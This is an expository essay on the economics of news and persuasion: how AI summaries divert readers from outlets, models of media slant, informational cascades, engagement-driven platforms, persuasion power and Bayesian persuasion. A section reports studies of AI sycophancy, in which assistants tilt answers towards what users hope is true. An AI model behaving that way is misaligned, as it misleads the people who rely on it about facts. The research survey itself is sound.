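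In a truthful market, the amount of new information that outlets produce depends on (1−λ)v/c, where 1−λ is the share of reading time that outlets keep, v is the value of a new story to readers, and c sets its cost. With the settings that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use in their diagrams, output is proportional to this ratio, so outlets that lose a quarter of their reading time produce a quarter less from a given pool. AI could offset this loss by cutting the cost of reporting, for example by searching documents. If it made stories a quarter cheaper to produce, output would not change.

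A cut in output also affects later reporting, because reporters build on what people already know. When this pool of knowledge is small, new facts are hard to find and understand, so v is low compared with c. When it is very large, the easy stories are gone and another story adds little. The pool can settle at a stable level between these extremes, but below a certain size it shrinks to nothing, because too little is known to make reporting worthwhile. A temporary shock can push it below that size, and it will not recover when the shock ends.

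People can use only the information that reaches them. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet measure this as γQ, where Q is the pool of true information and γ is the efficiency of finding and transmitting it. An AI system that summarises the news well raises γ, but if it also keeps readers away from the outlets, it raises λ. People notice the gain first, because γ rises immediately while the pool shrinks slowly. A 40 per cent rise in γ will still leave them worse informed if Q eventually shrinks by more than about 29 per cent.

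Li asked for a threshold that would show when the losses outweigh the gains. The equations give one in a special case that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use as an illustration, in which the value and cost of a new story depend only on γQ. With their diagram settings, the pool settles as follows:

| Transmission (γ) | Outlets' share of reading time (1−λ) | γ(1−λ) | Pool of true information (Q) | Usable information (γQ) |
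|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 6.18 | 6.18 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.12 | 5.21 | 7.29 |
| 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 4.54 | 6.35 |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 4.05 | 5.67 |

People end up worse informed whenever γ(1−λ) falls. A 40 per cent improvement in transmission is just enough to offset a fall in the outlets' share from 0.8, its value in the first row, to 0.6, but not a fall to 0.5. The pool is smaller in every row after the first, even where people are better informed.

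In this special case, better transmission can leave people worse informed only if it also diverts readers. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet describe another case in which people can end up worse informed, but it requires faster transmission to discourage reporting in some other way, for instance by shortening the time an outlet has a story to itself.

The same settings produce a sudden collapse. With γ at 1, the pool settles at about 3.9 if outlets keep 51 per cent of reading time, but shrinks to nothing if they keep 49 per cent. These numbers were chosen to make the diagrams clear, so they are not estimates of where a real threshold lies. The example does show that a small further loss of readers could do far more damage than the losses before it.

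Errors in AI answers currently limit how many readers AI systems divert from news sites, because people who do not quite trust an answer check the source. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet infer that AI systems could threaten the supply of news more as they become more reliable. AI systems could do this without being able to replace reporters, if they summarise well enough that people stop visiting news sites. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2026), in *AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge*, argue that AI systems are now in this position, since people are still better at investigating, though they expect that advantage may narrow. If AI systems could investigate too, the supply of new facts would depend much less on newspapers' income.

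Competition between AI companies may make this problem worse. A single dominant company would have some reason to leave news outlets enough income to keep reporting, because its own answers depend on their work. A company with many rivals gains all the readers it diverts from those outlets but bears only part of the harm from the lost reporting. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet raise this possibility without modelling it. The possibility runs against the usual hope that more competitors mean better information, although a dominant AI company would be dangerous in other ways.

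Lost income has a further cost, since Besley and Prat's model implies that a poorer press is cheaper for a government to capture.

### What the model leaves out

Outlets in the model have no reputation, so a newspaper that prints a lie today has the same readers tomorrow. CBS, by contrast, lost credibility and staff over the forged documents of 2004. If an outlet loses future readers by lying, a lie costs it more than the writing does, and θ is effectively higher. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet say that reputation might be an important extension. Concern for reputation would do most to deter outlets that want to last, and would hardly deter a website that someone sets up for a month and abandons.

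The model also leaves out subscriptions, on the ground that their limitations are widely accepted. A subscriber pays whether or not she visits the site on a given day, so an outlet funded by subscriptions loses less when an AI system answers her question first. But she may eventually cancel if she rarely visits, and someone who never reaches the site will probably never subscribe. The model omits payments from AI companies too, although some companies do pay. OpenAI, for example, has a content deal with News Corp, the owner of the *Wall Street Journal* (Gioino 2026, *Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz warns AI’s hunger for internet comments could degrade*).

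Li doubts that the model applies equally to all knowledge. Grants, patents and licences pay for much of science, so researchers depend less on visits than newspapers do. That difference could shrink if people also came to find scientific work mainly through AI systems. Li also complains that without even rough values for λ, ω, θ and γ, readers cannot tell how large the effects are or which matters most. The authors agree that these values need measuring, and studies of web traffic have begun to provide figures for λ.

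### What AI answers have done to publishers' visits

The best evidence comes from an experiment on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above many search results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on desktop computers. For two weeks, a browser extension hid the summaries from a randomly chosen group without leaving a gap on the page. Fewer than 5% of that group reported noticing any change.

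Google produced a summary for about 42 per cent of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary clicked on 0.38 outside pages on average, against 0.61 for people from whom the extension hid it. Seventy-two per cent of these searches ended without an outside click when the summary was shown, compared with 54 per cent when it was hidden. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no summary, which suggests that the summary caused the difference.

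People who saw summaries did not make up for this by searching more. Across all searches, including those with no summary, the figures imply roughly 15 per cent fewer visits to outside sites. An outlet that gets 40 per cent of its visits from search would lose about 6 per cent of its total visits. Clicks on advertisements in the search results did not change.

Google argues that its summaries send publishers better visitors. Agarwal and Sen later measured how long people stayed on sites they clicked through to and how often they left immediately, and found no difference between the groups. Links inside the summaries accounted for only about 8 per cent of clicks.

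The experiment also gives a hint about γ. People with and without the summaries rated their searches as equally easy and useful, so on this measure the diversion brought them no benefit. But people are poor judges of how well informed they are, and nobody tested what the participants knew. Two weeks is also far too short for any effect on the supply of news to appear.

Wikipedia provides a larger but less direct test. Google switched on AI Overviews for all American users in May 2024, but did not make them a standard part of search in Germany or France that year. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared search visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the same articles in German and, separately, in French. Through December 2024, visits to the English articles fell by about 5 per cent relative to the German and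 French ones, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

That estimate probably understates the effect on someone who sees a summary, since only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed summaries on only some searches. But it could also reflect some other change that affected English readers in the same months. The Wikipedia study also measures diverted readers without lost income, because Wikipedia carries no advertising and volunteers write it.

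Commercial publishers have reported larger falls. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey by Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body, in which the median publisher's referrals from Google search over eight weeks in mid-2025 were 10 per cent lower than a year earlier. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the AI summaries from other causes.

AI Overviews, introduced in May 2024, can explain only part of the later decline in visits to news sites. According to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), visits had already fallen after early 2023. Before May 2024 the decline was mostly in direct visits, while visits from search held steady. Afterwards both fell, but Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024.

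An intermediary can also help its sources. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan recount that visits to Spanish publishers fell when Google News, which listed headlines and linked to the articles, became unavailable in Spain. They suggest that AI summaries differ because the summaries often answer the question outright, so the reader has no reason to click. They also mention a study that found more comments and commenters on Reddit, which the summaries often cite, after the summaries appeared, so some sites may still gain.

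The studies support the first step of the argument, that AI answers divert visits. The average losses they measured are well short of the loss of half that destroys the pool in the diagrams. Losses may grow, since participants whom Agarwal and Sen sent to Google's conversational AI Mode clicked through even less, although many of them dropped out or found a way around it. None of the studies measured whether outlets then cut their reporting or whether the public ends up knowing less.

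### Worry about fakes and the demand for a trusted newspaper

If AI makes lies easier to produce, it may also make reliable newspapers more valuable. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily. In February and March 2025, about 17,000 of its readers took one of two picture quizzes. A randomly chosen half were asked which pictures AI had generated, and got 28 per cent of the answers right. The others were asked where real photographs were taken, and got 88 per cent right.

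The AI quiz made people more worried about misinformation. It also slightly reduced their trust in every news source the researchers asked about, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. Yet over the next three days, their daily visits to the newspaper's site were 2.5 per cent higher than the other group's. After five months, about 3 per cent of subscribers who had taken the AI quiz had cancelled, compared with about 4 per cent of those in the other group.

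Campante and his co-authors explain this with a model in which AI fakes make every source less reliable, but do less harm to an outlet that can check what it prints. People trust that outlet less but have more reason to use it, because the alternatives have lost more reliability. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet leave out reputation, and this is one way it could favour accurate reporting.

The experiment is encouraging for newspapers like this one, but it provides little evidence about others. About 94 per cent of the participants already subscribed, and visits rose only among heavy readers. In the July 2026 version of the study by Campante and colleagues, the extra visits faded within about three weeks, and the quiz did not change how much people said they would pay. A survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no effect on worry or trust, so the change in attitudes may have been short-lived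 or hard to repeat.

The longer-lasting gain was in subscriptions, and the researchers estimate it would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper. The newspaper's readers know it by name. If an AI system uses the same reporting without making its source clear, someone reading the answer has no particular reason to value the newspaper, however worried she is about fakes.

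## The case that audiences reward agreeable falsehood

Gentzkow and Shapiro's case for competition assumes that readers value the truth, but some economists and philosophers doubt that readers value it enough. If readers like to have their beliefs confirmed, an outlet that corrects them can lose customers to a rival that agrees with them. This distortion comes from demand, so it could persist even if every outlet were independent, well funded and interested only in profit.

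### Why voters have little reason to check

The argument starts with the economist Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Learning about politics takes time, and a single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter gains hardly anything by learning more and can sensibly remain uninformed. Economists call this rational ignorance.

Suppose electing the better candidate would be worth £5,000 to a voter, and her vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result. Choosing correctly is then worth a twentieth of a penny to her, which doesn't justify an hour checking the candidates' claims. If she were spending £5,000 on a car, she would bear the whole cost of a mistake, so an hour of checking would be worthwhile.

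The calculation changes for someone who votes to benefit others. If the better candidate would be worth £5,000 to each of 50 million people, the same tiny chance of deciding the election is worth £25,000 to them in total. Many people also follow politics out of duty or for enjoyment.

Rational ignorance explains why people know little about politics, but not why their errors lean one way. If people never checked anything, their errors would go in both directions. But a false political belief does so little harm to the person who holds it that she can choose her news for reasons other than accuracy.

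### Newspapers that slant towards their readers

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, modelled what happens when readers enjoy news that agrees with their beliefs. They imagine two reports of a rise in unemployment from 6.1 to 6.3 per cent, neither of which contains a false figure. One runs under the headline "Recession Fears Grow", quotes a gloomy economist and omits the earlier 6.1 per cent. The other runs under "Turnaround in Sight", quotes a cheerful stock-market strategist and reports a rise of 0.2 percentage points without giving the level.

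In their model, a paper receives data d and prints news n, which may differ from it. A reader who believes b dislikes slant, which costs her χ(n−d)², and also dislikes contradiction, which costs her φ(n−b)². The news that suits her best is a weighted average of what she believes and what the data show:

n = (φb + χd) ÷ (φ + χ)

Suppose readers believe the state of the economy is +4, the data show −2, and the two dislikes are equally strong. The newspaper will print +1, telling its readers that a shrinking economy is growing slightly. If φ is zero, readers want only information, so even a monopolist prints the data unchanged.

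When all readers share a belief, two newspapers will print the same slanted story, and competition only lowers the price. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest that this may happen in coverage of foreign affairs, where most readers may distrust the same country, and of the prosecution of people most readers dislike.

When readers disagree, a monopolist will slant towards the middle, provided their opinions are not too far apart. Two rivals instead move away from each other, because papers that resemble each other have to compete on price. Suppose readers' beliefs run evenly from −1 to 1, φ and χ both equal 1, and the right-hand paper slants towards 1.5. The model then implies these results for the left-hand paper:

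| Left-hand paper slants towards | Its price | Its share of readers | Revenue per 100 readers in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.88 | 62.5% | 117 |
| −1 | 2.71 | 54% | 147 |
| −1.5 | 3.00 | 50% | 150 |
| −2 | 3.21 | 46% | 147 |

The left-hand paper earns most by slanting towards a point beyond its most extreme reader. Moving to the centre would win it more readers, but at a much lower price. The right-hand paper stays at 1.5 for the same reason. Each paper is therefore more slanted than a monopolist would be, and someone who reads only one of them is worse informed than they were before the second paper arrived.

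This result depends on outlets charging readers. Two free websites funded by advertising have no price to protect, so if every reader uses one or the other, each gains readers by moving towards the centre. Outlets are still drawn towards beliefs that all readers share, whatever they charge.

Readers who buy both papers fare much better. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that papers slant by leaving facts out. If there are ten facts about the economy, six bad and four good, one paper might print all the good ones and two of the bad, while the other prints all the bad ones and one of the good. Someone who reads both sees all ten. If readers all shared one belief, both papers would leave out the same facts, and the second would add nothing. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that disagreement among readers improves accuracy more than competition does. A diligent reader may therefore be able to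 learn most about domestic politics, where people complain most about bias.

Reading both papers protects the diligent reader only if they omit facts rather than invent them, and if each prints what the other leaves out. She must also pay for the second paper and put up with its opinions, for a political benefit that is close to zero by Downs's calculation. Mullainathan and Shleifer treat her as hypothetical and too rare to affect what the papers print.

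### A market for justifications

In *The marketplace of rationalizations* (2022), the philosopher Daniel Williams extends the argument beyond newspapers. People can't make themselves believe that the moon is made of cheese, however much money they are offered. Williams infers that people who want to believe something for reasons other than its truth still need a justification they can take seriously. When many people want the same belief, others have an incentive to specialise in justifying it. These suppliers include pundits, bloggers and partisan television channels, and their audiences reward them with subscriptions, attention and admiration. Williams compares them to defence lawyers, who look for the best case for a conclusion the client has already chosen.

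Most of the justifications that media outlets supply need not be false. Williams cites research showing that newspapers with Democratic readers gave more space to scandals involving Republicans, and that newspapers with Republican readers did the reverse. People can't use a claim as a justification if they recognise it as false, so an outlet that makes false claims has to give its audience reasons to distrust whoever might expose them, such as universities or fact-checkers.

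Williams argues that demand for justifications rises when new evidence threatens a belief that people want to keep. Exposing an error can therefore attract new suppliers who explain the evidence away, whereas optimists about open debate expect the error to lose support once rivals expose it.

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, readers like to hear what they already believe. Williams thinks the demand is narrower. On this view, people mainly want reasons to think well of their own side and will change their policy beliefs quite easily. Republican voters largely accepted their party's reversal on trade and foreign policy under Donald Trump, so many of them cannot have been very attached to the earlier positions. Through the same years, right-wing outlets kept arguing that the Democrats were a threat and that the Republicans deserved to win.

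Williams offers some evidence for a demand of this kind. Partisans will pay to avoid the other side's arguments, which is odd if they want the truth. When fact-checkers showed partisans that a claim favouring their party was false, they accepted the correction but supported the party as much as before. He infers that the claim had only justified a loyalty they already had. But they may also have kept supporting the party because they had many other reasons to.

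People can also choose agreeable sources honestly. As Williams acknowledges, someone who thinks one party is usually right has some reason to consider the outlets that agree with it more reliable. He also calls his article speculative. The need for justification limits error, because people can eventually meet more contrary evidence than they can explain away. Justifications are also public goods, like reported facts, so their producers have the same trouble getting paid. This is probably less of a problem for them than for newspapers, since an argument costs less to produce than an investigation and many people will produce one just for the attention.

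### How sensible people pass on errors

Error can spread even among people who want only the truth. In 1992 Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described a process they called an informational cascade.

Suppose the residents of a town think their water is equally likely to be clean or contaminated. Each has one private clue, which is right two times in three. They give their verdicts one after another, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. If those verdicts and her own clue leave a resident thinking both possibilities equally likely, she goes by her clue.

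If the first two residents say "contaminated", the third can work out that both had clues pointing that way. Each clue doubles the odds of contamination, so they are now 4 to 1. If her own clue points to clean water, the odds halve to 2 to 1, and she should still say "contaminated". The fourth resident knows she would have said so whatever her clue, so her verdict gives him no new information. He is in the same position she was and also says "contaminated", as does everyone after him.

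With clues of this quality, the town settles on the wrong answer one time in five. If a hundred residents each voted by their own clue, the majority would almost never be wrong. People in the cascade reasonably defer to earlier verdicts, but in doing so they stop contributing their own evidence.

A cascade is also fragile, because the whole town is relying on two people's clues. One published test that residents trust can overturn it. It might never start if people gave their reasons along with their verdicts, but short posts and share buttons on social media convey verdicts much better than reasons.

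### Why platforms keep dubious items among the like-minded

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024), in *A Model of Online Misinformation*, study how a social media company behaves when its users reason correctly. A user who receives an article can share it, ignore it or publicly dislike it. She gains when others share it after her and loses when they dislike it, because being called out for spreading falsehoods is unpleasant. So she shares only what she thinks is probably true. She is also more willing to share an article if she expects others to share it.

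Her politics affects that judgement even though she makes no error. Suppose an article favours the right-wing candidate and comes from a source that is truthful half the time. Truthful articles favour the better candidate 80 per cent of the time, and misleading ones do so 40 per cent of the time. By Bayesian updating, a reader who was 90 per cent sure that the right-wing candidate is better should put the chance that the article is truthful at 64 per cent, while a reader equally sure of the left-wing candidate should put it at 31 per cent. If the source were truthful 95 per cent of the time, these figures would be 97 and 89 per cent, so both readers would probably share the article.

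The company controls who sees each article and wants as much engagement as possible, because engagement brings in advertising money. A reliable article gets the most engagement when it can spread to everyone. An unreliable one would soon reach people who disagree with its message, and they would dislike it and stop it spreading, so the company gets more engagement by circulating it among people who are inclined to believe it. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the algorithm which maximises engagement separates users by ideology as much as possible for unreliable articles, and not at all for reliable ones. The company has more reason to separate users when society is more polarised or the articles are more divisive.

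Error survives in this model even though the company does not want to mislead anyone and its users dislike falsehood. It survives because the algorithm keeps it away from the people most likely to object, which is the opposite of what Milton's open encounter requires. The result depends on the assumption that the company cares only about engagement. A company that feared losing advertisers or users over false stories would have some reason to show dubious articles to sceptics. The model also leaves out confirmation bias and outrage, which would probably make the problem worse.

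In a 2025 paper, *AI and Social Media*, the same three economists extend the argument to elections. AI systems that recommend posts to maximise engagement create echo chambers. Voters see fewer opposing views and become more polarised, and so do the parties' positions. Competition between the parties can also lead a platform to rely more on targeted advertising and less on subscriptions, and the advertisements polarise voters further.

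These effects do not arise when one party is dominant, because the platform then earns more from subscriptions. Presumably a party without serious rivals has less reason to spend heavily on targeting voters. Dominance can still lead to bad information, since a government with no serious opposition is well placed to capture the press. But political competition, which optimists count on to expose errors, can also fund the tools that divide the audience.

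### AI advice that leans towards what people hope

An AI assistant can slant its answer towards one person, whereas newspapers slant towards groups of readers. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI that has better information than the person it advises about some fact that matters to her. The AI's objective includes both accuracy and how well off she feels, so it has an incentive to tilt its answer towards what she would like to believe.

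Advice tilted toward what people want to hear harms them whether or not they expect the tilt. Someone who underestimates it treats the AI's accommodation of her views as evidence, so her political preferences begin to distort her factual beliefs. If she expects the tilt, she can subtract the predictable part, but she still learns less because the AI's answers vary less with the facts. Expecting the tilt can even make the advice worse, although she interprets it better.

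Egorov and Sonin find that tilting answers towards what people want to hear does most harm when their preferences and prior beliefs diverge, whereas the familiar worry about echo chambers concerns people who already believe what they want to hear. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose a tariff would raise prices by 6 per cent, and a voter who likes tariffs would prefer to believe that it won't raise them at all. An AI gives equal weight to how far its answer is from the truth and how far her resulting belief is from the one she would like to hold. It squares both gaps, as Mullainathan and Shleifer do, and chooses the answer that minimises the sum of the squares.

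| Voter | Belief before asking | Weight she gives the answer | AI's answer | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes what she hopes | 0% | half | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Suspects the truth | 6% | half | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Suspects the truth and is better informed | 6% | a fifth | 4.8% | 5.8% |

A voter who already believes what she hopes is true gets a more accurate answer than a voter who reluctantly suspects the truth. There is less to gain by flattering the first voter, because her own belief already pleases her, and the answer she gets brings her closer to the truth. The second voter's answer is more tilted and moves her away from a belief that was correct.

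The third voter has the same hopes and suspicions, but she knows more and relies less on the AI. Flattery would hardly change what she believes, so the AI gains little by tilting its answer and gives her a better one. Egorov and Sonin likewise find that better-informed people get more informative and less tilted advice. If they are right, the people who most need good advice get the worst advice. All three voters in this calculation are naive, whereas Egorov and Sonin also allow for people who see through the tilt.

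Knowledge may not always protect people from agreeable falsehoods. Williams cites a survey taken during Bill Clinton's first term, after the US budget deficit had more than halved. Moderately well-informed Republicans were more mistaken about the deficit than the least informed ones, perhaps because they had also absorbed more partisan arguments.

### Whether AI assistants flatter people

Sycophancy is an AI system's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than other people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, yet they trusted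 and preferred that AI.

AI models are usually thought to flatter users because companies train them partly on people's ratings, and people rate agreement highly. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model too agreeable, and partly blamed the weight it had given to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But flattery might persist even if nobody rewarded agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) considers a company that advertises its model's skill at, say, mathematics and wants users to think it equally good at tax law.

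A model that knows a subject well can give answers far from what the user expected, so a company that wants a weaker model to look expert has a reason to make it exaggerate. If users check all answers equally often, the company does best by making the weaker model exaggerate somewhat. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often, the company does best when some of the model's answers are closer to what the user already believes than the model's evidence warrants. People who accept agreeable answers and look up only the surprising ones may therefore give companies a reason to make models flatter them. This result is theoretical, but it would help explain why models give way more readily on some subjects than others. In earlier research, models adopted a self-described expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics.

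Flattery does not necessarily leave people worse informed. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of thirty, including investments, forecasts and choices about public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before they chose, some talked to an ordinary AI chatbot, some to one instructed to be more flattering, and some to none.

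The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than people who had no chatbot. They also became more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the chatbot to drive people apart. The more flattering chatbot brought participants together less, but it still did not push them further apart than having no chatbot.

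Conlon and Schwardmann think participants picked up useful information and took some flattery into account. Their explanation fits Egorov and Sonin's distinction between sophisticated and naive users, since people who used AI less frequently converged less. But most of the thirty decisions have little to do with the party loyalties Williams describes. A 2025 experiment by Rathje and others on four highly polarised political issues found that standard models had no effect on attitudes, while explicitly flattering or contrary models sometimes changed them.

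People may like some flattery but dislike a great deal of it, which would reconcile two studies that seem to conflict. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one, but the ordinary one already flattered people. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no increase in flattery over time. The market may be keeping flattery at roughly its present level, which is lower than many people feared but well above zero.

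Political advice needs a more careful test, because an assistant can follow a person's preferences without flattering her. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* describes an experiment with 36,300 invented voters during a Japanese election. The voters' policy preferences affected the AI systems' voting advice more than any other factor. A voting adviser ought to give preferences that weight, provided it describes the parties accurately. To detect flattery, researchers would have to vary a person's preferences and beliefs separately and check whether the facts in the answer change, as Egorov and Sonin propose.

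### Giving people what they want

A natural reply is that markets exist to give people what they want, and some people want agreeable news. Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News* calls bias "not a product defect, but a feature". Few people object when a local paper praises the local football team. A reader who enjoys a slanted newspaper has arguably spent her money well, and it is condescending to tell her that she should have bought a less slanted one.

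The reply works when a reader suffers the consequences of her own mistakes, which voters mostly do not. Suppose ten million voters each get £20 a year more enjoyment from flattering news than from accurate news, but if they all read flattering news, they elect a government that costs each of them £100 a year. A reader who switches to accurate news alone gives up £20 of enjoyment and still gets the bad government. Each would be £80 a year better off if they all switched, but no outlet can sell them a collective switch, because it can sell only to one reader at a time. Economists accept the same argument about exhaust fumes, where each driver's choice is reasonable but the combined result is bad air for everyone.

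The reply also depends on buyers knowing what they are buying. On Williams's account they cannot know, because a justification works only on someone who takes it for impartial information. When researchers ask people what they want from AI, truthfulness is among the traits they mention most often, according to *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026). Some people did choose the flattering AI, and an economist might treat that choice as better evidence than what people say they want. But they were more likely than people who chose another AI to say that their choice understood them best, and no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

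Neither objection shows who should intervene. An elected government depends on the same people as the newspapers, and politicians can win votes by telling people what they want to hear. A regulator who answers to those politicians would face some pressure to protect errors the majority likes.

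## The case that influence over opinion follows wealth and position

Audiences can choose only among the ideas that reach them, and some people find it much easier than others to reach an audience. In *Power and Progress*, the economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) use the term "persuasion power" for a lasting advantage in getting one's views heard and accepted. Persuasion power can work even if nobody hides or distorts a fact that a rival could expose. An idea whose supporters have no money, reputation or contacts may go unheard without anyone having refuted it.

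### How influence feeds on itself

Acemoglu and Johnson accept that luck affects which ideas spread, but they think some kinds of people have much better odds. The political scientist Farrell (2024) quotes their reasons in *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon*. Money pays for publicity and sometimes for politicians and journalists. Contacts help because people listen to friends and former colleagues. For example, Wall Street got its concerns onto the political agenda partly because people moved between finance and government. Political rules determine who helps set the agenda, and a president can sometimes dictate it.

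People also tend to imitate those who seem successful. According to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2024), power once came from physical strength or military prowess but now usually comes from status, which makes other people easier to persuade. Deferring to successful people is often sensible, but success in one field can win trust in another. Ferdinand de Lesseps used his fame from building the Suez Canal to promote a canal in Panama, where 22,000 people died. Suez is flat desert, while Panama had hills, floods and yellow fever, so his success at Suez was weak evidence that the Panama plan would work.

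Influence also brings people more status and money, which help them spread their ideas further. Acemoglu and Johnson think this effect is especially important for technology, because people who profit from a new technology gain more say over what to develop next.

How much this matters depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose a tycoon leads a rival by 100 points on some measure of influence. If the lead shrinks by 20 per cent a year, it will be down to 33 after five years. If it grows by 10 per cent a year, it will reach 161 in the same time and keep growing until something else stops it. Acemoglu and Johnson call the feedback strong and want other groups to have enough power to counteract it.

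The main example in *Power and Progress* is the technology industry, whose leaders the book accuses of a "monopoly over agenda setting". Reason's *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress* objects that the book portrays the industry as a single clique. Technology companies do compete, but they have little reason to question an assumption that benefits them all. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that peaceful persuasion should not count as power. Even if he is right about the word, some people may still be much better placed than others to persuade.

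### Choosing what an investigation can find

People with wealth or office can often decide what evidence is collected. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much a person gains from this control when the listener is perfectly rational and knows what that person is trying to do.

In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can choose which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report everything he finds.

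If he does not investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If he establishes the truth in every case, she convicts 30. He does best with an investigation that incriminates all the guilty defendants and some of the innocent ones. Let x be the share of innocent defendants that it incriminates. Out of 100 defendants, 30 + 70x will look guilty, and 30 of those will be guilty. The judge convicts them if

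30 ÷ (30 + 70x) ≥ 1/2

This holds as long as x is no more than 3/7, or 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. The judge therefore convicts 60 people, although she knows that half of them are innocent and that the prosecutor planned it that way. She can't tell which half, so acquitting all 60 would be no more accurate. The investigation clears the other 40, who are all innocent.

The prosecutor cannot get more than 60 convictions, because the judge's estimates of each defendant's chance of guilt must average the 30 per cent she started with. They do if she puts 60 defendants at 50 per cent and the other 40 at zero. The maximum conviction rate is the share of defendants who are guilty divided by the certainty the judge requires. If she required 90 per cent certainty, he could get only 33 convictions. Robertson studies a judge who is more upset by convicting an innocent person than she is pleased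 by a correct verdict. If she is twice as upset, she needs 75 per cent certainty, and the maximum falls to 40 convictions.

The prosecutor's investigation doesn't make the judge's verdicts any more accurate, even though the evidence is honest and she interprets it correctly. She convicts 30 innocent people instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones, so she makes as many mistakes as she would have without it.

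A mayor who wants a new stadium might be in a similar position. If voters will approve any stadium they think has at least an even chance of paying for itself, he can choose which consultants to hire and what to ask them so that as many doubtful projects as possible reach that level.

The result depends on the prosecutor controlling all the evidence. The judge is exactly undecided about the 60 people she convicts, so even a little more information would improve her verdicts. A defence lawyer who could run his own tests would have good reason to re-examine those cases. Wealth therefore matters partly because it determines who can pay for a second investigation.

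The example also assumes that the prosecutor reports honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he could not exceed 60 per cent under any other rules of communication. In a related example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a government commissions reports from its central bank. If the bank is too weak to resist interference, firms stop taking its reports at face value and the government persuades them less.

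Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobbyist who funds a study to influence a politician. The politician can choose any point on a scale of policies, so there is no single threshold for the lobbyist to push her across. In their example, his best choice is either a study that reveals everything or no study at all. But industry-funded studies often favour the industry more than independent ones do. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest, as one explanation, that the people these studies are meant to influence are not fully rational.

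### Passing on only the studies that suit

A propagandist can mislead people without funding any studies, as the tobacco industry showed. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest* published an article called "Cancer by the Carton", and a year later the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to use science to counter the evidence linking smoking to cancer. They set up a research committee, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet emphasising studies favourable to smoking, some of them by scientists outside the industry.

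Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, model the tactic of promoting convenient independent research, which they call selective sharing. In their simulations, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Those who think the new treatment is better test it, share their results and update their beliefs. Policymakers do no research, start out sceptical, and hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist who wants them to prefer the old treatment sends all of them every genuine study in which the new one worked less than half the time.

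Suppose the new treatment works 55 per cent of the time, and each of twenty scientists tests it on ten patients in every round. By chance, about 26 per cent of the studies will make it look worse than the old one, so the propagandist has about five to send out each round. The policymakers think the true rate is either 55 or 45 per cent, so each success they see multiplies their odds that it is 55 by 55/45, and each failure divides them by the same amount.

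A policymaker who hears from the propagandist and ten of the scientists will typically lower her odds on the new treatment by about two thirds each round. If she starts 25 per cent confident in the treatment, she will be about 1 per cent confident after three rounds. Meanwhile, scientists who see all twenty studies typically raise their odds more than fiftyfold each round.

Larger studies give the propagandist much less to work with. With twenty scientists and the same treatments, the model implies the following:

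| Patients in each study | Studies that point the wrong way | Scientists a policymaker must hear for her belief to move towards the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 16 of 20 |
| 50 | 20% | 4 of 20 |
| 100 | 13% | 2 of 20 |

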